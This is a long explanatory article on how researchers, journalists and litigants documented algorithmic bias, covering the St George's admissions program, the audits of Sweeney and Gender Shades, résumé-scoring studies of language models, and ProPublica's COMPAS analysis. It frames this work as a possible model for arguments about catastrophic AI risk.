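# How the AI bias field met the demand for documented harms, and whether its methods transfer to catastrophic AI risk

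## What critics asked for when they called algorithmic bias hypothetical

Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system's errors or outcomes systematically disadvantage some groups of people. The system may be a short set of scoring rules written by hand or a model that a computer derived from millions of records. Lenders, employers, courts and advertisers use such systems to sort people, so bias can keep members of a group from getting a loan or a job interview.

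In the mid-2010s a growing number of American officials, lawyers and computer scientists warned that algorithmic bias would become widespread as organisations handed more decisions to software. Sceptics often replied that the harm was hypothetical. Within a few years, researchers, journalists and litigants had named specific systems, measured disparities and identified victims. People who warn about catastrophic AI risk, meaning the possibility that AI contributes to mass casualties or an irreversible loss of human control, now meet a similar reply. Unlike the bias critics, they also have the problem that the event they fear has never happened. Whether they can borrow anything from the earlier field depends partly on what the sceptics of the 2010s were asking for.

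### Bias in computer systems before the dispute

Documented cases of bias predate the argument about whether they existed. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), in *Bias in Computer Systems*, examined 17 systems from fields including banking, medicine and law. They reserved the word "bias" for systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others, and required both conditions. They excluded a random glitch that damages one applicant's credit record because, though unfair to that applicant, it could have happened to anyone. They traced at least 28 deaths during the Gulf War to a software error that made American Patriot missiles less accurate the longer they ran, but excluded that too because the error was systematic without involving unfairness.

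Their opening example was airline booking. In the 1980s, two booking systems dominated the US market, American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo. Both ranked flights with a formula that favoured journeys on a single carrier. If a traveller flew from Phoenix to New York on American and then on to London, the formula placed American's London flight above a British competitor's, although the traveller had to change planes and clear customs either way. Each screen showed only two to five options, and travel agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen, so a slight preference in the formula could decide whether a competitor survived. Most of the other airlines complained to the antitrust division of the US Justice Department.

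Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias by the point at which it enters a system. Preexisting bias comes from society, or from the people who commission and design the software. For example, a loan program that marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods encodes an old lending practice. Technical bias comes from design constraints and choices. When a flight-booking system has a small screen, the designers' choice of ranking determines which airlines a travel agent sees. Emergent bias appears only in use, after circumstances have changed. A booking system that favours single-carrier journeys does no systematic harm when all its airlines fly national routes, but it becomes unfair once international carriers join, even though the program hasn't changed.

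The booking case harmed companies, and Friedman and Nissenbaum described many of their other examples as "plausible cases", not observed ones. An earlier case at a London medical school had harmed people and led to an official finding.

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School, began writing a program to do the first screening of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and make the process more consistent. He studied how he and his colleagues graded applicants and adjusted the program until, in 1979, its decisions matched the selection panel's 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 it was doing all the initial screening. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It could deduct 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three points on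 average.

Two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to Britain's Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a medical journal editorial, said the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or origin. The school tried to trace those affected and offered places to three people it had rejected. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls that most colleagues ostracised him for reporting the program, and that he heard he had lost any chance of a professorship.

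The evidence in this case was unusually good because the discrimination was written in code, where investigators could read the number of points, whereas a human panel leaves no such record. But the program had copied the panel. Lowry and Macpherson wrote that it was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system", so someone could accept every fact about St George's and still deny that the computer was the problem. The school even had a better record than most of its neighbours, with non-European names among 12% of its students, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this more worrying than reassuring, because it raised the question of what was happening at other schools.

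### What counts as discrimination in US law

Most of the later dispute took place in the United States, where the law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. *Big Data* (2016), a report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gives the example of a lender that refuses to lend to single people. The refusal is unlawful even if the lender's data accurately show that single people repay less often.

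Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it. Lending by postcode can have this effect because some ethnic groups are concentrated in particular areas. The company can defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, and the other side can answer that a less harmful practice would meet the same need.

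US agencies use a rough threshold for hiring called the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and screening software passes 100 of the men and 35 of the women to interview. The men's rate is 50% and the women's is 35%, so the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold. If the software had passed 40 women, the ratio would have been exactly 80% and the rule would not have flagged it. A flag is a reason to investigate further, but it does not make the software illegal or show how the gap arose.

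The St George's case resembles disparate treatment because the program took points off for the inferred trait itself, whereas the warnings of the 2010s were mostly about disparate impact.

### An argument from how data mining works

Solon Barocas, a researcher on technology and society, and Andrew Selbst, a lawyer, first posted a widely read version of the warning, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), in August 2014. The paper is about data mining, in which a computer searches past records for patterns that separate, say, good employees from bad ones, and then applies those patterns to new people. They went through the technique and asked where discrimination could enter, rather than starting with a list of victims.

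Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, explained the reasoning to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law. An employer must first turn "good employee" into something a computer can measure, such as staying in the job for a year. Reasonable people would choose different measures, and each choice can help or hurt a protected group.

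Next, the computer learns from examples, which it treats as correct. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, the computer will extend that pattern to future applicants. If the employer has hired few older people, the records may include too few of them to show what their success depends on.

The records also lack detail. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's college, though it may indicate little about the applicant's skill. Members of some groups attend prestigious colleges less often, so the system misjudges them more often. More detailed records would help, but they cost more to collect than the name of a college.

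The hardest case involves a proxy, which is useful information that is also closely tied to a protected trait. Evolv, a company that sold hiring software, found that the distance between home and work was among the best predictors of whether an employee would quit. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance also correlates with race. Evolv left distance out of its model, while other companies kept it in theirs.

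Barocas and Selbst concluded from these steps that discrimination through data mining was a real prospect, and that it would be unintended far more often than deliberate. They also thought it would be hard to address through the law. An employer can defend a practice that predicts job performance, and data mining is designed to find predictors. Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute, "would appear to bless its use", they wrote. Even a bad model can be hard to challenge if it was built on biased records, because there are no unbiased records to compare it with and it will do well on ordinary tests of accuracy.

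If Barocas and Selbst's argument was right, the harm would be difficult to see even where it was common, so the shortage of known cases in 2014 was only weak evidence that it was rare. The shortage was not evidence that the harm was common, either. Nearly every step of the argument depends on a condition, such as past decisions having been prejudiced or the sample having been skewed. Investigators can use such reasoning to decide where to look, but not to work out how many employers were affected or how many people were turned away. Barocas and Selbst also did not want employers to give up data mining, which they thought could reduce discrimination. They told the commission that discounting it altogether would be "a perverse outcome".

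### The case for dismissing the warnings

In 2014 President Obama ordered a 90-day review of "big data", a loose term for collecting and analyzing very large datasets. The review was about privacy, but PBS reported that discrimination came up as an unexpected concern when officials met business leaders and privacy advocates. Civil rights leaders, for instance, described employers who mapped where job applicants lived and used that to rate them. The White House report that followed, *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values*, listed as a significant finding that big data "could enable new forms of discrimination and predatory practices".

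That July, Castro and Korte of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, listed the report's concerns by page number in *A Catalog of Every "Harm" in the White House Big Data Report*. They counted 37 and called all but two "purely speculative", meaning that the White House had cited no evidence that the harm was occurring at the time.

The tally is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the 37 entries have nothing to do with discrimination and instead concern government power, student records or the chilling of free speech. Some are too general for any evidence to settle, such as the remark that big data might be "a threat to cherished liberties". Unequal treatment was the only kind of harm with any evidence in a list meant to show how thin the evidence was. Castro and Korte accepted two cases of it, one from an academic test of search advertising by the researcher Latanya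 Sweeney and the other from a Wall Street Journal investigation of retail prices.

Castro and Korte still had a serious argument for waiting. Markets, social norms or newer technology may prevent a theoretical harm, while a rule against it can take away benefits that people already enjoy. Legislators also have trouble deciding which practice to forbid when they have no actual case to examine. Castro and Korte granted that more problems might surface and that broader laws might become necessary. Until then, they wanted policymakers to identify specific problems and write narrow remedies for them.

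The same exchange happened again in January 2016, when the FTC published its report on how big data might affect poor and underserved consumers. Castro replied in a statement from the Center for Data Innovation that the agency had found tangible examples of benefit but "could only speculate about how consumers might be harmed", and that existing law covered the risks the agency raised.

FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen supplied the economic reasoning in a separate statement, which the FTC printed as an appendix. She supported the report and called worries about inaccurate data legitimate. But she argued that businesses buy data to be accurate, and that a company that wrongly turns away good customers leaves them for a competitor with a better algorithm. Her best example was credit. Lenders need no new technique to find reliable borrowers among the rich, nearly all of whom have credit files.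 Poorer people include both good and bad risks, and many have little or no credit history, so better analysis helps the reliable borrowers among them most. She warned that giving "undue credence to hypothetical harms" could distract from genuine harms and discourage tools that promised to help disadvantaged people. She asked participants in the debate to test such harms with "economic reasoning and empirical evidence".

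In May 2016 the White House returned to the subject with *Big Data: A Report on Algorithmic Systems, Opportunity, and Civil Rights*, which covered credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination* describes two groups of concerns, problems with the data that go into an algorithm and problems with its inner workings. The White House cautioned against assuming that such systems are "objective simply because they are data-driven", as quoted in GovInsider's *US report warns on big data discrimination*.

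Advocates and sceptics each found support in the White House report on big data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which was campaigning for algorithmic transparency, presented it as a warning in *White House Report Points to Risks with Big Data* (2016). Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, Joshua New welcomed it in *The White House is Starting to Get it Right on Big Data* because it treated data as part of the solution to discrimination. But he complained that "every single harm presented is hypothetical", whereas several of the benefits were concrete. In his view, fear of the technology would hold back tools that could reduce human prejudice.

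That point is strong when the alternative to a biased program is a biased person. At St George's, the panel that Franglen's program replaced had been making much the same choices, so keeping the panel would not have helped the applicants it marked down.

The argument from competition is weaker because it covers only mistakes that cost the company money. St George's had about 12 applicants for every place. A school in that position can reject many good candidates and still fill its classes with good ones, so its errors hurt the people it rejects rather than the school. Barocas and Selbst had similarly noted that assessing a minority group more accurately may cost an employer more than it brings in. Competition also gives no protection against a proxy that predicts well, because a rival with a better algorithm would also discover that commuting distance matters. Ohlhausen acknowledged in a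 footnote that some people feared data that were too accurate, and that certain uses, such as lists of people who easily fall for scams, could undermine market forces. She thought existing law dealt with those.

Her main claim was also a forecast, that competition "may well resolve" companies' misunderstandings of poor consumers. She cited economic studies of credit, pricing and labour markets in support. Like Barocas and Selbst, she had a mechanism and a few examples, but in early 2016 neither side could show how often the systems then in use treated people unfairly.

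### Three demands in one word

Critics who call a harm "hypothetical" may be questioning any of three things: whether the harm happens, whether the system caused it, or whether it is large enough to justify action.

Castro and Korte made all three objections. For 35 of the White House's concerns, they questioned whether any harm had occurred. For the search advertisements, they accepted that the harm had occurred but questioned its cause, suggesting that it might have less to do with big data than with the conduct of advertisers, in which case a new privacy law would not address it. They attributed the price differences to weak competition in poorer neighbourhoods, and added that charging different prices usually leaves consumers better off. They concluded that neither case would justify new privacy laws, which is partly a judgement about the size of the harm.

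Each complaint requires different evidence. One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm has occurred. Showing that the system caused it requires a comparison, either with what would have happened without the system or with how the system treats someone who differs only in the trait at issue. Showing that the harm is large requires figures for a whole population and a judgement about how serious the harm is, on which people can disagree even when they agree about the figures.

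At St George's, investigators could confirm the discrimination by reading the program. It was attributable partly to the program, which deducted the points, and partly to the panel, whose standards the program had copied. It affected an estimated 60 people a year, about 3% of applicants to a single school. Nobody could extend that estimate to other schools, because the national application form did not record ethnicity, and the share of minority students admitted means little without the share who applied. The commission therefore recommended adding a question about racial origin to the form, which Lowry and Macpherson found ironic because it meant identifying minority applicants in order to protect them.

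Thirty years later, private companies held most of the missing records. Barocas and Selbst told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that researchers had struggled to get access to real-world datasets. The people asked for evidence were often outside the companies that held it. A researcher and a newspaper had found the two harms in the 2014 catalogue by examining what those companies showed to the public.

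## Testing systems from the outside

People who cannot see a company's records can still give its system inputs and compare the outputs. Researchers call this an audit, but Vecchione, Barocas and Levy observed in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) that the word now covers almost any empirical study of an algorithm. In the stricter sense, an audit is an independent assessment of a named system against stated expectations, made to hold someone accountable.

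Suppose an investigator suspects that a résumé-screening program favours men. The investigator decides which output to count, such as an invitation to interview, and submits pairs of résumés that match in everything except the first name, Anna on one and Peter on the other. The investigator then compares the share of invitations for the two names. Because the résumés otherwise match, differences in education or experience can't explain a gap.

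Luck can still produce a gap between the groups. Suppose a résumé-screening program invites 30% of the men and 20% of the women, with 100 résumés in each group. A gap that large would turn up about one time in ten even if the program ignored names. With 1,000 résumés in each group, it would almost never happen. Investigators calculate this probability before they report a disparity, and they usually want it to be below 5%.

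### From housing tests to résumés

Researchers used outside testing to study discrimination before they applied it to software. In the 1940s and 1950s, before Americans had civil rights statutes to enforce, civic groups worked with researchers to record discrimination and used the results to persuade people to change. In the 1970s, the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies in which testers went through the process of looking for a home. In paired testing, two people who differ in race but are otherwise similar approach the same landlord or seller, and researchers compare how they are treated. According to Vecchione and colleagues, the housing studies showed discrimination against Black tenants and buyers across the country and influenced federal policy.

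Matching testers so that they differ only in race takes a lot of work and never fully succeeds. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment in which Ayres and Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain at about 150 car dealerships. The testers were all between 28 and 32, wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and memorised answers to likely questions. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than their offers to white men. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) also pointed out in *Auditing Algorithms* that testers usually know what behaviour the study is looking for, so critics can allege that they subtly provoked the behaviour.

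Written applications avoid both problems. In the early 2000s the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with invented résumés, four to each employer. They put white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg on some and Black-sounding names such as Lakisha and Jamal on others. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. An applicant with a Black-sounding name would have needed about eight more years of experience to make up the difference.

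Researchers still argue about what the employers were reacting to. A name can suggest social class as well as race, and some employers may prefer familiar names or may not have noticed the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan offered evidence against these other explanations, and the textbook chapter notes that they wouldn't make the employers' behaviour acceptable. Others repeated the experiment, and a 2016 survey lists 30 studies in 15 countries. A later analysis of American studies found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans between 1989 and 2015. With enough repetition, the method can measure a trend across a whole labour market.

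An algorithm audit usually has a narrower aim than a housing audit. The housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was among landlords, and no individual landlord mattered much. But when one search engine handles nearly all of a country's searches, a study of search engines is a study of that company. Sandvig and colleagues therefore thought algorithm audits would resemble investigative reporting or a prosecutor's inquiry more than a survey, and they expected the companies to fight back.

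### Sweeney's test of arrest advertisements

One of the two harms that Castro and Korte accepted in 2014 came from a test of this kind. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard researcher, had searched Google for her own name and seen an advertisement suggesting she had been arrested. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records, and she found no arrest record under her name. Searches for three women named Jill brought up neutral advertisements from the same company, although its database held arrest records under all three names.

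A handful of examples could be coincidence, so Sweeney (2013) ran a systematic test in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*. She used 63 first names, consisting of Latanya, Latisha and others that birth records from Massachusetts and California associated strongly with Black or white babies. Most of the others came from earlier studies, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's. Google's explanations showed that the advertisements depended on an exact first and last name, so she also needed the full names of real people. She found 2,184 by searching for phrases such as "Ebony PhD" and by using PeekYou, a website that lists people with an online presence. Among the people whose photographs she could find, the first name had correctly predicted race for 88% of the Black-identifying names and 96% of the white-identifying ones.

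In September and October 2012 she searched for every name once on Google.com and once on Reuters.com, a news site to which Google supplied advertisements. She cleared the browser's stored data before each search so that earlier searches would not affect the results. Several companies advertised public records, but of the four largest only Instant Checkmate used the word "arrest".

| Website | First names | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest | Share |
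|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com | Black-identifying | 488 | 291 | 60% |
| Reuters.com | White-identifying | 638 | 308 | 48% |
| Google.com | Black-identifying | 366 | 335 | 92% |
| Google.com | White-identifying | 66 | 53 | 80% |

If race and wording were unrelated, a gap as large as the one on Reuters would arise less than once in 1,000 tries, and one as large as that on Google less than once in 100. Sweeney also applied the four-fifths rule, counting a neutral advertisement as the favourable outcome, though she noted that the rule covers employment, not advertising. On Reuters, 40% of the advertisements for Black-identifying names were neutral, against 52% for white-identifying names, a ratio of 77%. On Google the figures were 8% and 20%, a ratio of 40%. The gap is 12 percentage points on both sites, so Google's ratio looks much worse mainly because neutral advertisements were rare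 there for both groups.

The pattern had many exceptions. On Reuters, "arrest" appeared in 86% of the advertisements for DeShawn and 23% of those for Jill, but also in 81% of those for Dustin, a white-identifying name, and in only 25% of those for Imani, a Black-identifying one. Some of the rates are based on very few advertisements. Imani had eight on Reuters, and Dustin's 100% rate on Google came from one.

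The exceptions also raise a statistical worry, because Sweeney's calculation treats every advertisement as separate evidence. On Reuters, 47 of the advertisements were for people called Dustin and may have had a common cause. The main finding still holds if each first name counts only once, with the average arrest rate on Reuters more than ten percentage points higher for the Black-identifying names than for the white-identifying ones.

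Sweeney could not tell why this happened. An advertiser could give Google several versions of an advertisement, and Google's software would gradually favor the version that attracted the most clicks. Instant Checkmate might have supplied more arrest wording for Black-identifying names, or it might have supplied the same wording for every name and the public might have clicked on "arrested?" more often when the name sounded Black. Google's methods for storing and delivering advertisements quickly might also have played a part. Instant Checkmate's founders told Sweeney that they had assigned wording by groups of last names, not first names. She had no way to check this from outside, and she wrote that the study "raises more questions than it answers".

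### Five designs for an audit

The following year Sandvig and colleagues set out five ways to do such research. The most direct is a code audit, in which the researcher reads the program. A rule that US regulators adopted in 1984 set a precedent by requiring the owners of airline booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria on request. But internet companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets, and publishing the code can help spammers. Reading the code may not reveal much anyway, since the result often depends on the data the program processes. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that anyone would find a line of code that openly penalised people who weren't white. The St George's program had contained something close to that, but it was a short set of rules written by one man.

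In a noninvasive user audit, the researcher asks ordinary users what they saw, or collects their search results with their permission. This doesn't disturb the platform, but people misremember, and users who get different results may differ in many other ways. A scraping audit sends a website many automated requests and records the replies. It works well for public information, but it also lacks random assignment, so causes are hard to separate.

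A sock puppet audit restores experimental control by using programs that pose as users and differ only in the trait of interest. The textbook chapter describes one in which Datta, Tschantz and Datta created simulated users and set their gender in Google's advertising settings. Google showed advertisements for a career coaching service that promised large salaries more often to the simulated men than to the simulated women.

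Sandvig and colleagues preferred a crowdsourced audit, which gives the same tasks to paid or volunteer human testers. It costs more, and testers who sign up online are rarely a representative sample. They favored it mainly because writing a program that poses as a person might be a crime. Hiring people to do what the program would have done appeared lawful, though they admitted that this distinction seemed absurd.

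### Gender Shades

Some products are easier to test because the company sells access to anyone who wants to build on them. Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research used such access to test software that labels a photographed face as male or female.

In two collections of photographs that researchers commonly used to test face-analysis software, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a program could fail on darker faces and still score well. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had a high share of women in parliament and whose populations were near one end or the other of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and Buolamwini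 and Gebru grouped these into lighter and darker. In the finished set, 45% of the people were women and 46% had darker skin.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the share of each group that the software mislabelled.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
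| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A customer who saw only the last column might have thought that all three products worked reasonably well. Separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people would have shown a problem but understated it. The errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the mistakes. Face++ was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so skin colour alone does not explain its results.

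The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, which could have explained the higher error rates for darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament had portraits of consistent quality and members with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's system mislabelled 23.8% of the darker women there and nobody else. IBM's and Face++'s systems mislabelled 33.1% and 36.0% of the darker women. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so a perfect score for that group means little by itself, but the high error rates for darker women are based on more than 150 faces.

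This result is stronger than Sweeney's in one respect, because the label came straight from the product and nobody could attribute the mistake to an advertiser or to the public's clicks. The cause of the mistakes was still unclear, though many people assumed that the companies had trained their software on too few dark faces. Muthukumar and colleagues later tested other gender classifiers in a laboratory and, as the textbook chapter reports, argued against that explanation. They suggested that the training photographs included many celebrities, that the women among them wore more visible make-up than most women do, and that the software had learned to treat make-up as a sign of being female.

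### Access, terms of service and computer-crime law

Buolamwini and Gebru could test products that were on public sale. Many other systems, such as an employer's private hiring software, are closed to the public, and owners can block access to those that are open. Researchers created guest accounts to test whether Airbnb hosts discriminated by name, and found that hosts accepted 50% of requests from guests with white-sounding names and 42% from those with Black-sounding names. They had planned to cover more than five cities, but Airbnb's software detected the unusual activity and began to shut the accounts down. A platform could also leave suspected fake accounts open but treat them differently, which would distort the results without the researchers noticing.

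Websites' terms of service often ban fake accounts and automated requests. In the United States, breaking these terms also seemed to risk prosecution, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to a computer, and prosecutors could argue that the website's owner decides what is authorised. One *Auditing Algorithms* co-author had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. Even lawful studies could meet resistance, and Sweeney thanked Harvard's lawyers for making publication possible "in the face of legal threats". She had collected a large second batch of results before announcing her findings, because an online advertiser can change its behaviour overnight.

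In 2016 Sandvig and other researchers sued the US government to challenge the law. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to see whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a public website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the act. The planned research was therefore not criminal, so he dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the Constitution protected it. The following year the Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who had taken money to search a licence-plate database.

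The decision in *Sandvig v. Barr* reduced the threat of prosecution for researchers but gave them no right of access to companies' systems. It came from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it. Companies can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

### Language models as recruiters

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made the résumé experiment much cheaper. Anyone who pays for access can submit thousands of invented applicants without wasting an employer's time. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues asked five models to score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and scored Black men lower. At a typical cut-off, the differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly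 one to three percentage points.

The same year, Karvonen and Marks reported a different pattern in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Earlier tests had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate would remove the bias. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, models consistently recommended interviews more often for Black candidates than for white candidates, and more often for women than for men, with gaps of up to 12%.

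Both experiments show that changing only the applicant's apparent identity can change the outcome. Black men gained in one and lost in the other, which suggests that the direction of the effect depends on the model, the instructions and other details. An employer can't assume either result applies to its own hiring. Companies have since released several newer generations of models, so the exact figures are out of date.

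### From a disparity to an injured person

A careful audit is good evidence that a disparity occurs. The textbook chapter calls such studies "an existence proof of discrimination", and after Sweeney's, nobody could reasonably call unequal treatment in online advertising purely speculative. But a system that passes an audit may still discriminate in ways the investigator didn't test. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of published audits, therefore treats the method as a diagnostic tool within a larger effort.

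Whether a test can show who is responsible for a disparity depends on the investigator's role. Datta and his co-authors acted as users, so they couldn't tell whether the coaching service had asked Google to show its advertisements to men or Google's software had produced the disparity. Later researchers bought advertisements on Facebook themselves, without targeting either sex. The audience was still skewed, which implicated Facebook's delivery system. Investigators can sometimes also work out the rule that a system follows. The Wall Street Journal's reporters tested the website of Staples, an office-supplies retailer, by setting their stored location to each of some 42,000 US postcodes. Customers in richer areas tended to see lower prices, but the factor that explained most of the variation was whether a competitor had a shop within about 20 miles.

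Estimating the size of a harm is harder than finding a disparity. An audit usually looks at a single step in a longer process. Of more than 100 hiring studies in an analysis that Vecchione and colleagues cite, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and those found substantial further discrimination after the callback, so studies that stop at the callback understate the problem. A test can also overstate the harm if its conditions are unrealistic. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon's face recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the group had accepted matches at 80% confidence, when the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The group replied that 80% was the default setting, so police were likely to use it. Settling the dispute would require knowing which setting police departments used.

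*Gender Shades* tested software on portraits of parliamentarians, and mislabelling a portrait did not harm the person in it. Face recognition has harmed people, including Robert Williams, whom police wrongfully arrested in front of his family after a system misidentified him. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, names him in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* as the first winner of its Gender Shades Justice Award. But the software in his case was used to identify someone, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru had tested whether software could tell women from men. Their error rates can't be used to estimate how likely such an arrest was, and only later government tests measured identification errors on a large scale.

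Sweeney's subjects were real people whose careers could be harmed, including graduate students, professors and state legislators. She could show which advertisement appeared beside each name, but not whether an employer had ever seen one and hired someone else because of it.

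## Investigative journalism and the COMPAS dispute

Investigative reporters are often better placed than outside testers to find out what happened to the people a system affected, because they request documents from public agencies and track down the people named in them. They also write for a much larger audience than academic journals do.

Reporters documented one of the two harms that Castro and Korte accepted in 2014. In December 2012 Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, Jeremy Singer-Vine and Ashkan Soltani of the Wall Street Journal published *Websites Vary Prices, Deals Based on Users' Information*, which reported the Staples finding. Shoppers had suspected for years that online shops adapted prices to customers. One Amazon customer saw the price of a DVD drop after he deleted his cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor. But according to *Does everyone have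 a price?* (2025), the Staples case was the first hard evidence of the practice. Shipping costs did not explain the differences in Staples' prices.

Staples probably did not intend to charge poorer people more. *Personalised Pricing* (2025) explains that the discounts near rivals' shops made commercial sense because a customer who can buy printer paper around the corner won't pay a high price online. Their side effect on poorer customers resembles disparate impact, except that US discrimination law does not generally treat income as a protected trait.

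Julia Angwin, who had led a privacy team at the Journal, later joined ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. There she, Jeff Larson and Surya Mattu examined another company's location-based prices, which were higher in neighbourhoods where many people of Asian descent lived (*Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*, 2025). In 2016 the three of them and Lauren Kirchner investigated software that courts used when deciding whom to keep in jail.

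### How the reporters obtained the scores

The company Northpointe made COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. It draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. One asks whether a parent ever went to jail, and another whether "a hungry person has a right to steal". None asks about race. The software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk that the defendant will commit another crime. Northpointe told the reporters some of the factors in its formula but kept the exact calculation secret.

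In 2014, US attorney general Eric Holder warned that risk scores might be adding to unfair disparities in the courts. He asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them, but it did not. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) described earlier tests of how well COMPAS predicted new crimes. A 2009 study by a Northpointe founder and two colleagues put its accuracy at 67% for Black men and 69% for white men. Researchers at Florida State University found "equivalent" accuracy across races in Broward County, Florida. Neither study checked whether COMPAS wrongly labelled one race as dangerous more often than another. New York State's evaluation covered more than 16,000 people on probation but did not look at race.

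The reporters chose Broward County because it was a large county that used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they filed a public records request and obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They used jail and prison records to determine when each person had been free to commit a new crime.

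The reporters counted a person as having reoffended if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, the period used in Northpointe's guide. They left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. Misspelled names and wrong birth dates in some records led to false matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4% had such an error.

This method would not work on a private employer's hiring software, because public records laws generally cover only government bodies. It also requires records of what happened afterwards, which Florida keeps for people it arrests but which don't exist for how rejected job applicants would have performed.

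### Two kinds of mistake

The main analysis included 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters combined medium and high into "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies took more interest in those scores than in low ones.

| Outcome within two years | COMPAS rating | Black defendants | White defendants |
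|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | Low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend | Higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended | Low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended | Higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. These are its false positive rates. Its false negative rates, the shares of reoffenders it had rated low risk, were 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. Its overall accuracy was similar, at 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants, but it more often overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated the risk of white defendants.

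A separate COMPAS score for violent crime did worse. Only 20% of the people it flagged went on to commit a violent offence, and its false positive rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

The reporters also tested whether criminal history could explain the racial gap, using logistic regression, which estimates the effect of one trait while holding others constant. Among defendants with the same age group, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of charge and later reoffending, Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a medium or high score for general reoffending. The regression left out education and employment, which were part of the COMPAS formula, so this result doesn't show that COMPAS used race. Tim Brennan, a Northpointe founder, told the reporters that a score becomes less accurate if it omits items correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness.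 Barocas and Selbst had described such proxies two years earlier.

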